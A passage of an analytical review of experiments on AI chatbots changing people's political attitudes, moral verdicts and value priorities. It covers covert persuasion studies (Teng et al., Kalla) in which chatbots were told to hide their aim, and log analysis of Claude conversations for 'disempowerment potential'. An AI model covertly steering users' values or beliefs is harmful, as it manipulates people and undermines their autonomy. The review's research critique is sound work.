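Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*. In their Talk2AI project, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with an AI about climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. Each participant kept the same topic and model throughout. After every conversation, participants rated how strongly they still held their initial arguments, and those who started out highly convinced rarely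 drifted to low conviction.

The design makes it hard to know how much resistance this shows. Participants didn't rate their conviction until after the first conversation, so the results would miss any drop during it. The researchers also describe no comparison group that answered the same questions without discussing the topic with an AI. During the first three exchanges of each conversation, the platform offered ready-made replies, such as asking the AI whether it was sure, which may have encouraged people to argue back.

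The participants reported some change of opinion, particularly those who trusted AI more. Trust was also the most important factor in the Canadian election data, so people's trust in the source may predict who is persuadable better than the strength of their attitude does. But Carrillo and colleagues asked people to judge how much a conversation had changed their minds, and people who trust AI may be more willing to say that it influenced them. The title's claim that AI can persuade *only* susceptible people goes well beyond this evidence, especially since AI changed the average participant's opinion in much larger randomised experiments.

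### Have people's values changed, or their beliefs about consequences?

A simple model of a person's attitude to a policy multiplies the importance of each value by the policy's expected effect on it, then adds up the results:

attitude = (importance of freedom × effect on freedom) + (importance of security × effect on security)

Suppose Ana gives freedom an importance of 6 and security 4, and thinks the cameras would reduce freedom by 2 and increase security by 1. Her attitude is (6 × −2) + (4 × 1) = −8, so she is opposed. If a chatbot convinces her that cameras prevent far more robberies than she thought, and she raises their expected effect on security to 4, her attitude becomes (6 × −2) + (4 × 4) = +4. If it instead persuades her that security matters much more than freedom, and she changes the importance of freedom to 2 and security to 8, her attitude also becomes (2 × −2) + (8 × 1)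 = +4.

Researchers can't distinguish these two changes by asking only about cameras, but they can by asking about other policies too. Suppose Ana also opposes phone tapping because she expects it to have the same effects she originally expected from cameras. New facts about cameras would leave her attitude to phone tapping at −8, whereas new value priorities would move it to +4 as well.

The psychedelics experiment allows a rough version of this check. If the AI had made people value personal liberty more, their support for legalising cannabis should have risen too. Among strong opponents, support for the ballot measure rose by 14.8 points, but support for legalising cannabis did not rise. In the middle group, the effect was similarly smaller for cannabis than for the ballot measure. Attitudes to drugs in general moved by an amount between the two, as they would if people had changed their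 minds about psychedelics, which are one kind of drug.

This points to a change in specific beliefs more than a change in values, but it isn't conclusive. Attitudes to cannabis may have been more settled than attitudes to psychedelics, so a small shift in values might not have moved them. Among strong opponents, the statistical model accounted for 85% of the variation in later answers about cannabis but only 39% for psychedelics.

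The role of facts supports the same conclusion. When researchers told chatbots to avoid evidence, the chatbots lost much of their influence on voters, and models that made more claims were more persuasive. But people may not have absorbed the claims. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people might take a large number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. A long list of crime figures could also make Ana think more about security and give it more weight, even if she forgot every number. To find out directly whether a conversation changes people's value priorities, researchers have to measure those priorities before and after it.

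Even if only beliefs changed, the new attitude would not necessarily be a better alignment target than the old one, because the person may now be worse informed. In the 2025 experiments, the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If Ana supports the cameras because of a false statistic, her values haven't changed, and the city would serve them less well by following her new answer than her old one.

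### Attitudes and actions can move separately

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI that changes attitudes changes behaviour by a corresponding amount, as might be expected if strong attitudes guide behaviour. They used 14,779 British adults and eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their name and email address. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a neutral topic.

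The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first study, and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. These estimates are very imprecise because there were so few combinations. By a standard approximation, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 in the first study and −0.6 to 0.8 in the second, so a fairly strong link is possible.

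Comparing strategies gives firmer evidence that effects on support for a petition differ from effects on signing it. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of the eight strategies for increasing support but the least effective for getting people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Combining all the strategies was the most effective, raising it by 23.7 points. Helping people plan how they would act and asking them for gradually larger commitments also produced more signatures than information did.

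The two effects also appeared in different people. In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among participants who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already did. Similarly, in the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues found that chatbots made a candidate's supporters somewhat more likely to say they would vote, but had no clear effect on whether the other side's supporters said they would.

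A city therefore can't avoid AI influence simply by watching what residents do instead of asking what they think. If a chatbot encouraged everyone who already opposed the station cameras to sign a petition against them, signatures could rise sharply without any resident changing their mind. A planning assistant that treated signatures as a measure of opinion would mistake more activity among existing opponents for growing opposition.

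Behaviour can also return to normal within months. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation, about three times the increase that professional fundraisers achieved. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the fundraisers. A donation or signature made soon after a conversation may reveal as little about a person's lasting priorities as a survey answer given at the same time.

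## Experiments in which AI shifts moral judgments and value priorities

The experiments on policies and candidates mostly measured attitudes, so they gave only indirect evidence of whether anyone's values had changed. Several newer experiments give more direct evidence because participants were asked about right and wrong or about their values. Their measures differ considerably, from verdicts on single cases to general styles of moral reasoning and value priorities.

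### Verdicts on single cases

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to judge eight acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly and a teacher hitting a sleeping pupil's hand with a ruler. Participants rated each act from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral), talked with a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. In four of the eight conversations, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to shift the rating. In the other four, it talked about something unrelated, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

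The first rating determined which way the chatbot argued. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the wrongdoer's motives or the pressure they were under. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness by bringing up foreseeable harm or the duties of the person's role. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot chose a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal its aim.

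| Cases | First rating | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

These averages cover the 26 people who had cases of every kind. Among all 47 participants, ratings in the lenient cases fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. Participants' ratings of how much punishment each wrongdoer deserved changed much less consistently.

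Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew. They also conclude that participants were unaware of it, because participants found the persuading chatbot about as likeable and convincing as the other one. This is weak evidence that they were unaware, since people can still like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

### Regression to the mean

Some of the change could have happened without any persuasion. *Regression to the mean* is the tendency for more ordinary scores to follow unusually high or low ones. Someone who usually rates an act 7 may rate it 8 one day because of a passing mood or a slip, and will probably give a lower rating next time. If the average and spread of ratings stay the same, the expected second rating is:

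expected second rating = average + *r* × (first rating − average)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two ratings. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found a correlation of .66 for moral dilemmas judged a week apart. With that figure and an average of 5.5, cases that start at 7.49 should fall to about 6.81 without any persuasion, and cases that start at 3.19 should rise to about 3.98. The actual two-week ratings were 6.97 and 4.67. This suggests that regression to the mean could account for the whole two-week change in the lenient cases and about half of it in the strict ones. The estimate is rough because the correlation comes from other people and other dilemmas.

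The design makes it hard to separate persuasion from regression to the mean, because the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where regression would have moved them anyway. The average rating didn't change after unrelated conversations, but this doesn't rule out regression. Those cases included both high and low first ratings, so falls in one group could cancel out rises in the other. If the researchers had chosen the chatbot's direction at random for every case, regression would have affected both directions equally, and the difference between them would have measured persuasion.

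In their supplement, Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the cases with unrelated conversations into those initially rated above 5 and those rated below. Ratings didn't change significantly in either group over the five minutes, but they did for the cases the chatbot argued about. This is a good answer for the immediate effect, especially in the strict cases, where ratings rose by 1.25 points.

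The researchers' answer for the two-week effect is much weaker. Between the second and third ratings, the high-rated comparison cases fell significantly and the lenient cases did not. In the supplement, they treat this as proof that persuasion lasted. But if the lenient cases stayed where they were, the gap between the two groups narrowed, so the chatbot's effect shrank. To find out how much remained, the researchers would have to compare the first and third ratings in both groups.

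Even the immediate effect may not come entirely from the chatbot's arguments. People might soften a harsh verdict after thinking about a teacher's motives for five minutes, whoever they were talking to, and a chat about cats gives them no reason to think about the teacher. A better comparison would be a chatbot that discussed the same act without favouring either side.

The paper's title refers to moral *values*. A change in values should also have affected people's ratings of acts they hadn't discussed, as with Ana's view of phone tapping. The published averages allow a crude check, because 21 of the 47 people gave no low ratings in the persuasion cases and so heard arguments only for leniency. Subtracting the other 26 people from the total shows that, over the two weeks, these 21 lowered their average rating of the discussed acts from 7.46 to 6.60 and of the undiscussed acts from 5.80 to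 5.39. They may have become a little more lenient in general, or they may have been unusually severe on the first day, but 21 people are too few to tell.

### Reasoning from rules or from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to change how people reason across many cases. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o. The *deontological* one applied moral rules, such as never intentionally sacrificing a person, and the *utilitarian* one favored whichever outcome does the most good overall.

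Answers to ordinary dilemmas can't separate these two ways of reasoning. Someone who agrees to kill one person to save five may care a lot about the five, or may just not mind killing much. *Process dissociation*, which the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, separates the two using two kinds of dilemma. In *incongruent* dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so rules favor rejecting it and consequences favor accepting it. In *congruent* dilemmas, a similar act does too little good to justify the harm, so both favor rejecting it.

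The method assumes that consequences decide a person's answer with probability *U*. When they don't, a rule against harm decides it with probability *D*. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The share of congruent dilemmas in which the person rejects harm, *C*, should then equal *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*. The share for incongruent dilemmas, *I*, should equal (1 − *U*) × *D*. Solving these gives:

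*U* = *C* − *I*

*D* = *I* / (1 − *U*)

Suppose Ana rejects the harm in 8 of 10 congruent dilemmas and 6 of 10 incongruent ones. Then *U* = 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and *D* = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. After talking with the utilitarian chatbot, she rejects the harm in 9 congruent dilemmas and 3 incongruent ones, so *U* rises to 0.6 while *D* stays at 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. She now accepts the harm in 7 incongruent dilemmas instead of 4, and under this method the change counts entirely as greater concern for consequences. If she had talked with the rule-based chatbot instead and then rejected the harm in 9 congruent dilemmas and 7 incongruent ones, *U* would have stayed at 0.2 and *D* would have risen to about 0.88.

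In Study 1, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again. Right after the discussions, the group with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.90 standard deviations higher on *D* than the other group, and the group with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.98 higher on *U*. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, which is fair for *U*, but the gap in *D* shrank by about two-fifths.

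Participants were randomly assigned to a chatbot, so the gaps between the groups show that the two chatbots had different effects. Regression to the mean should affect both groups equally, so it should not explain the gaps. But Study 1 had no group that judged the dilemmas three times without a chatbot, which makes it harder to tell how far each chatbot moved people from where they would otherwise have been. Repetition alone probably didn't cause the changes, because the score that each chatbot did not target stayed about the same.

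Reusing the dilemmas is a more serious limitation. By the third round, participants had already discussed all of them, in about two and a half exchanges each. They could have remembered, for example, that the chatbot had said it was wrong to push the man, and repeated that answer without having changed how they reason. Lyu and colleagues argue that two weeks is long enough to weaken such memories, and take the result as a sign of "deep internalization". A test with new dilemmas would show whether participants had learned a way of reasoning or only the answers to these 20 dilemmas.

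### From dilemmas to policies

Study 2 provided a partial test by asking people about policies the chatbots had not discussed. It randomly assigned 274 Americans to judge the dilemmas with one of the two chatbots or alone. Compared with people who judged alone, those with the utilitarian chatbot scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on *U*, and those with the rule-based chatbot scored 0.77 higher on *D*. The rule-based chatbot also lowered *U* by 0.75, which it had not clearly done in Study 1, so its influence was less selective than the first study suggested.

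Participants then rated 11 proposed policies on seven-point scales. Lyu and colleagues report that by raising *D*, the rule-based chatbot reduced agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for all 11. One proposal would let the government monitor communications and use face recognition in public spaces, much like Ana's station cameras. The estimated effect on agreement with it was −0.29 points. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant effect through *D* on support for any policy.

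These are *indirect effects*, calculated by multiplying how much the chatbot raised *D* by how much lower people with a higher *D* rated the policy. The first estimate comes from random assignment, but the second is a correlation, so some other difference between people with high and low *D* scores could explain it. An indirect effect can also be negative when the randomly assigned groups give a policy the same average rating, because the chatbot may influence ratings in other ways that cancel it out. Comparing the groups' average ratings is the simplest way to learn whether the conversations changed people's views of surveillance.

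The affected policies are also an odd mix. They include legal protection for abortion, limits on gun ownership, compulsory military service and the torture of terrorists, and few people would support or oppose all of these. Lyu and colleagues plausibly suggest that thinking in rules makes people wary of endorsing any change that might do wrong. But every proposal introduced something new, so a rule-based chatbot may have just made people more inclined to say no. Testing proposals to repeal existing policies would help to distinguish a new moral outlook from a general reluctance to approve things.

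### Value priorities after a conversation that names no values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested models that were supposed not to take a position, unlike the chatbots in the experiments above, which had one to defend. The researchers gave 200 American adults three real dilemmas that people had posted online, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city when one's partner prefers to stay. After writing advice on each dilemma, participants filled in a different third of a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory.

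Before writing their second piece of advice, 150 participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models were instructed to help participants think without recommending anything, and the instructions mentioned no values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that set out the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI for the first or third dilemma.

The main outcome was *personal focus*. The questionnaire groups values into openness to change (such as self-direction), self-enhancement (power and achievement), conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (concern for others and for nature). The first two groups serve a person's own interests, and the last two concern relations with others. Weighted by the number of items in each group, the score is:

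personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each group's score is relative to the person's average answer across the questionnaire, so people who agree strongly with everything don't appear to have stronger priorities.

Compared with readers of the fixed text, people who had talked with a model moved towards personal focus on a six-point questionnaire scale by 0.43 points (0.51 standard deviations) with ChatGPT, 0.38 (0.46) with Claude and 0.31 (0.37) with Gemini. After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, and none were statistically significant.

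Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which rose by more than half a point. Concern for others fell relative to other values because people gave higher ratings overall but rated concern for others about the same as before. It would therefore be misleading to say that the models made people care less about others. The result is less worrying for Ana's question about freedom and security than the overall score suggests, because the value that rose most was neither of these.

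Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial models' outputs reflected values typical of wealthy Western countries, and suggest that users shifted toward those values. Their experiment did not test this. All three dilemmas set a person's own interests against other people's, and a model that helps someone think through a job offer may naturally discuss salary and career. Conversation also took about four minutes longer than reading, so extra thought could explain some of the shift. Asking people to discuss the dilemma with a human, or to think about it alone for just as long, would help separate these explanations.

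The disappearance of the effect also has more than one possible explanation. The whole session typically lasted 29 minutes, so the shift was gone within minutes, while the values people report in yearly surveys tend to change far more slowly. The shift may have faded with time. But the third questionnaire also followed a new dilemma, so the shift may instead have been tied to the dilemma people had discussed and would have come back if they had returned to it. The gap closed partly because the control group's personal focus kept rising slightly and partly because scores in all three conversation groups fell.

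### Advice on everyday choices

Whether to respect such changes depends partly on the role reasons play in them. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) tested this role in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, using everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, a man has agreed to sell his laptop to his uncle for $200 and then finds he could get $300 online.

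In the first study, 189 people in Britain read AI-written advice that favoured either the selfish or the considerate option. On a 100-point scale, answers were about 13 points more selfish after selfish advice. It made no detectable difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a man with a PhD in philosophy, even though participants considered the philosopher more reliable.

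In the second study, 490 people first tried out an AI adviser. Half got useful advice and the others got nonsense, which in one case meant recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. People rated the adviser that gave nonsense far lower, but its later advice on the moral question changed their answers just as much as the useful adviser's did.

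In the third study, 663 people read selfish advice with sensible reasons, no reasons or absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated. Advice with no reasons made answers 6.9 points more selfish, and adding sensible reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Absurd reasons made the advice backfire, and answers became 6.9 points more considerate. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and then defer to it.

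That conclusion is probably slightly too strong. Judging by the reported averages, answers moved by about 10 points with sensible reasons, so reasons may have added a small effect that the study could not confirm. The version without reasons also restated the dilemma, including the higher price, which is itself the main reason to sell online. Still, most of the movement did not depend on an argument. Models that made more factual claims were more persuasive about policy, so people may rely on an adviser's unexplained recommendation more in small moral matters than in political ones.

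In a dissertation, Wolff found that people often abandoned an initial moral decision when advice opposed it, and that AI and human advisers had similar effects. People revised their decisions more often when they found the advice helpful. By contrast, people's opinions of the adviser did not predict whose judgments changed in Rahman and colleagues' experiment or how well advice worked in Landes and colleagues'. Low trust in AI may therefore protect moral judgments less than it seemed to protect political ones in the Canadian election experiment.

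AI can also influence how people judge their own habits. *Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (Karakaş and Jaeger, 2025) surveyed 101 people before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. Participants became less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but no less convinced that it is normal or nice. They may have come to see meat as less necessary because they learned something about nutrition, not because their values changed. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the model's influence from the effects of thinking about meat or guessing what the researchers wanted.

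### Did people change their values or their answers?

| Experiment | What moved | Size at once | Later | Were the later questions new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on acts | 0.4 points towards leniency, 1.25 towards strictness (nine-point scale) | Still shifted after two weeks, but regression may explain much of it | No |
| Lyu and colleagues, Study 1 | Reliance on rules or consequences | 0.90 and 0.98 standard deviations between groups | 0.53 and 0.73 after two weeks | No |
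| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations | Near zero one task later | Yes |
| Landes and colleagues, Study 1 | Verdicts on everyday choices | About 13 points between groups (100-point scale) | Not measured | – |

The experiments differ in too many ways to show that AI changes verdicts and reasoning for weeks but value priorities only for minutes, although that would fit the idea that broad values are harder to change than opinions about particular cases. The chatbots in the first two experiments argued for a side, and Lyu and colleagues' participants had 20 discussions. Rahman and colleagues' participants had one conversation, with a model that was meant not to influence them.

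The last column suggests another explanation, that people may have kept particular answers without changing the values behind them. Effects lasted when the researchers repeated the questions that people had discussed with a chatbot, and vanished when they used a new dilemma and new questionnaire items. An experiment could test this explanation by having a chatbot argue for one value, then measuring value priorities and verdicts on old and new cases several weeks later.

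### What is missing: a test of firmly held values

None of these experiments shows whether people with firmer values resisted better. Lyu and colleagues did not examine differences between individuals, and Landes and colleagues compared different kinds of advisers and advice. Rahman and colleagues asked participants at the start how important ten values were to them, but used the answers only to describe the sample.

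To choose their cases, Teng and colleagues had 42 other people rate how confident they were in their judgments. Average confidence in the chosen cases was between 3.6 and 5.5 on a nine-point scale. The researchers also picked acts that people considered moderately wrong, so that judgments could move in either direction. Their results are therefore most informative about judgments that people hold without much confidence, and provide little evidence on whether five minutes with a chatbot could make someone more lenient about torture.

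The dilemmas in Lyu and colleagues' experiments have a similar limitation. Few people have ever had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several others, and about half of the ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study changed within a week anyway. A chatbot that changes these answers may be influencing people who had no settled view. An equally large effect on a question people had argued about for years would be much more worrying.

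A proper test would fit an equation such as this one, where *strength* is certainty, importance or moral conviction, measured beforehand:

later answer = *a* + *b* × earlier answer + *c* × chatbot + *d* × strength + *e* × (chatbot × strength)

Here *chatbot* is 1 for people whom the chatbot tried to move up the scale and 0 for a comparison group. If *c* is positive and *e* is negative, the chatbot moved people with stronger views less. A strong link between strength and the later answer, *d*, would not show this, because that link could exist even if everyone were equally easy to persuade.

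Testing whether firmly held values resist a chatbot's persuasion takes many more people than showing that the chatbot has an effect on average. If researchers split a sample into a firm half and an unsure half, the difference between the halves has twice the standard error of the average effect, so they need four times as many people for the same precision. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, with the three models pooled, the standard error would be about 0.11 points for the average shift and about 0.22 for the difference between the halves. The smallest difference they could reliably detect would then be about 0.6 points, although the average shift was less than 0.4. They would probably detect a difference if the firm half had not moved and the unsure half had moved by 0.75 points, but they could easily miss one if the firm half had moved half as much as the unsure half.

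## Influence in ordinary use of AI

In most of these experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. Outside the laboratory, people use chatbots to rewrite an email or plan a meal, and may go weeks without mentioning politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested how much of the persuasive effect remains under those conditions.

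### Eight weeks of quiet argument

Kalla's preregistered field experiment randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first group used a custom-built chatbot that, without revealing its aim, argued against each person's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

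Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. This larger effect shows that people's views on the policy could change, so fixed views can't explain the small effect of hidden persuasion. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

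The estimate of this small effect is also imprecise. If the three groups were the same size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, and the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.05 and 0.12. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow that range. Even an effect of 0.12 would be only a third of the effect of one open conversation.

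An average of 0.034 could mean that every user met the argument and moved by 0.034, or that one user in ten brought up the policy and moved by 0.34 while nobody else moved. In the second case, the chatbot would not move most users, but it would be nearly as persuasive as an open debater to anyone interested in the subject, such as Ana, who spent a week asking about crime on the trains. Timing also matters, since the effect of an argument that came up in the second week may have largely faded by the eighth.

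The experiment covered one economic policy for eight weeks and did not measure broad values. Its chatbot always argued against the user's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. A commercial assistant with a fixed slant would push everyone the same way and give people who already agreed with it more reasons for their view.

### Why exposure is limited

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political scientist John Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it. A person must do both, in that order, to be persuaded. In survey experiments, researchers deliver the message themselves. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, they gave recruited participants up to 500 seconds with a chatbot that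 argued against a higher minimum wage.

A political campaign has to pay for people's attention. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) calls getting that attention the difficult part. It cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional methods. That saving is much smaller than the low price of generating text would suggest.

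Exposure is less of an obstacle when users raise the subject themselves, because someone who asks a chatbot whom to vote for is already willing to receive an answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots, and about 42% of those users said they used them to search for information.

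People may also resist a chatbot's arguments less than a person's. In the studies in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI and others that it was a human, although a language model wrote all the replies. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. People might argue harder about a value they cared about, though, since most have little at stake in when they exercise.

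### Influence that comes with help

People can also take in an argument while getting help with something else. In 2023, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked people to write a post about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those participants' posts leaned towards the assistant's side, as did their answers to a survey afterwards. In a 2026 follow-up on political issues, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and other colleagues found that warning people about the assistant's bias did not remove the effect.

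Warnings may work better when the AI is openly making a case. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some participants read a general warning before a model tried to change their minds over at least three exchanges. Its title indicates that the warning helped, which is a more hopeful result. A warned reader can look for holes in an argument, but a warned writer sees only a convenient way to finish a sentence, which she regards as her own once she accepts it. Similarly, people in the choice-blindness experiments moved further towards a false answer when they had to give arguments for it.

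Advice can change what people do while barely changing their beliefs. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly gave them information about past inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI about inflation and their own finances, both, or neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally recommended spending less. The advice changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but it had little effect on how uncertain they were, how they explained inflation or how well they understood economics.

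Although this was an experiment, participants asked about their own affairs, as they would at home. Many may have needed to spend less, and the result does not show that anyone's values changed. But the AI gave a great many people the same advice, and a system that inferred priorities from spending could mistake the effect of that advice for a growing concern with security.

### Looking for distorted value judgments in real conversations

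Records of real conversations avoid the artificial setting. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's value judgments, actions or beliefs about reality. They call this *disempowerment potential*, rather than actual disempowerment, because it is rarely possible to tell from a transcript what the user's own values were.

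One Claude model first discarded conversations with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. A second, more capable one rated the rest as having no, mild, moderate or severe potential of each kind. For value judgments, the ratings depended largely on how much the user handed over:

- *None:* the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- *Mild:* users occasionally ask for its opinion on values but keep the final say.
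- *Moderate:* users regularly treat it as the judge of right and wrong, for instance by asking whether they are a good person.
- *Severe:* users systematically leave moral judgment to it.

The table combines severe rates, as reported by the technology news site The Decoder, with Sharma and colleagues' count of conversations containing signs that a distortion had actually happened. These signs include regret about following the AI's advice. The last column also draws on conversations with moderate potential.

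| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

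The absence of detected cases for value judgments is only weakly reassuring. A user whose values have shifted may be happy with the new ones and express no regret, and a user who does regret something may never return to tell the chatbot. Sharma and colleagues therefore treat their counts as probable lower bounds.

The severe rates could also be too high. The researchers report that over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe". Severe cases are also so rare that if the model wrongly rated 1 in every 2,100 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce the whole severe rate for value judgments.

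Rates per conversation also understate how many people are affected over time. Someone who has ten conversations a week has 520 a year. If every conversation carried the same independent risk of 1 in 2,100, about 22% of these users would have at least one severe case within the year. The real share is probably lower, because people who ask a chatbot for moral verdicts are likely to do so repeatedly.

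This classification would miss much of what Kalla tested. A chatbot that quietly argued for one side but left the final decision to the user would be rated only a mild risk for value judgments, although its one-sided information might be rated a moderate risk for beliefs. If Ana's chatbot told her only the most vivid stories about robberies, a rater reading the logs would see a problem only if they noticed what it had left out.

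Users don't reliably object to such conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. Training a model on these ratings could therefore teach it to make more value judgments for people. The share of rated conversations with such potential seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether the models or the people rating them changed.

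### Who asks AI for advice

Participants in laboratory studies are all given the same conversation with an AI, but people at home choose whether to have one. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied who declines. They had 121 people in the United States and Britain complete a 21-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's values, then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma put two values in conflict, such as when preparing for a presentation (achievement) clashes with a close friend's birthday (benevolence).

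Participants then chose which of the three chatbots, if any, they would use for new tasks. They chose none in 12% of choices about asking for advice, 27% of those about letting a chatbot draft a message and 38% of those about letting one act for them.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers measured the strength of each person's value priorities as the average gap between their scores for competing values. People with larger gaps declined more often. The correlation was .23 for advice and .29 for drafting, but for letting a chatbot act it was .14 and not statistically significant.

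| Strength of value priorities | Declined advice | Declined drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest third | 5% | 16% |
| Middle third | 15% | 24% |
| Highest third | 17% | 41% |

If this holds in real life, AI will most influence people with the weakest priorities. The difference is modest for advice, where 95% of choices in the lowest third and 83% in the highest still went to a chatbot. It is larger for drafting, at 84% against 59%. In the writing-assistant experiments, which also involved drafting, warnings did not remove the AI's influence.

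The finding should be replicated before anyone relies on it. The choices were hypothetical, and with 121 people, the true correlations could plausibly be anywhere from about .05 to .39 for advice and .12 to .45 for drafting. People who tend to choose the ends of a rating scale would also score as having stronger priorities, whether or not they held their values more firmly. And a large gap between two values measured once does not show that the gap would last or that arguments would not change it.

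People who want advice may not want agreement. When Park and colleagues had participants pick a chatbot to ask about a dilemma, the most common choice (40%) was the one that argued from their preferred value, but against the action that value favoured. Another 31% picked the one that matched both the value and the action. The researchers inferred which action participants favoured from the questionnaire, so some may have favoured the opposite action from the start. But if people seek out advisers who share their values and challenge their conclusions, they will hear the kind of arguments that changed central political attitudes as easily as peripheral ones in Brandt and Vallabha's experiments.

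How much people need help also affects how exposed they are to an AI's influence. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, and the more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had disempowerment potential. Someone leaving a marriage may have firm values and still rely on a chatbot for a month.

### Do small effects add up?

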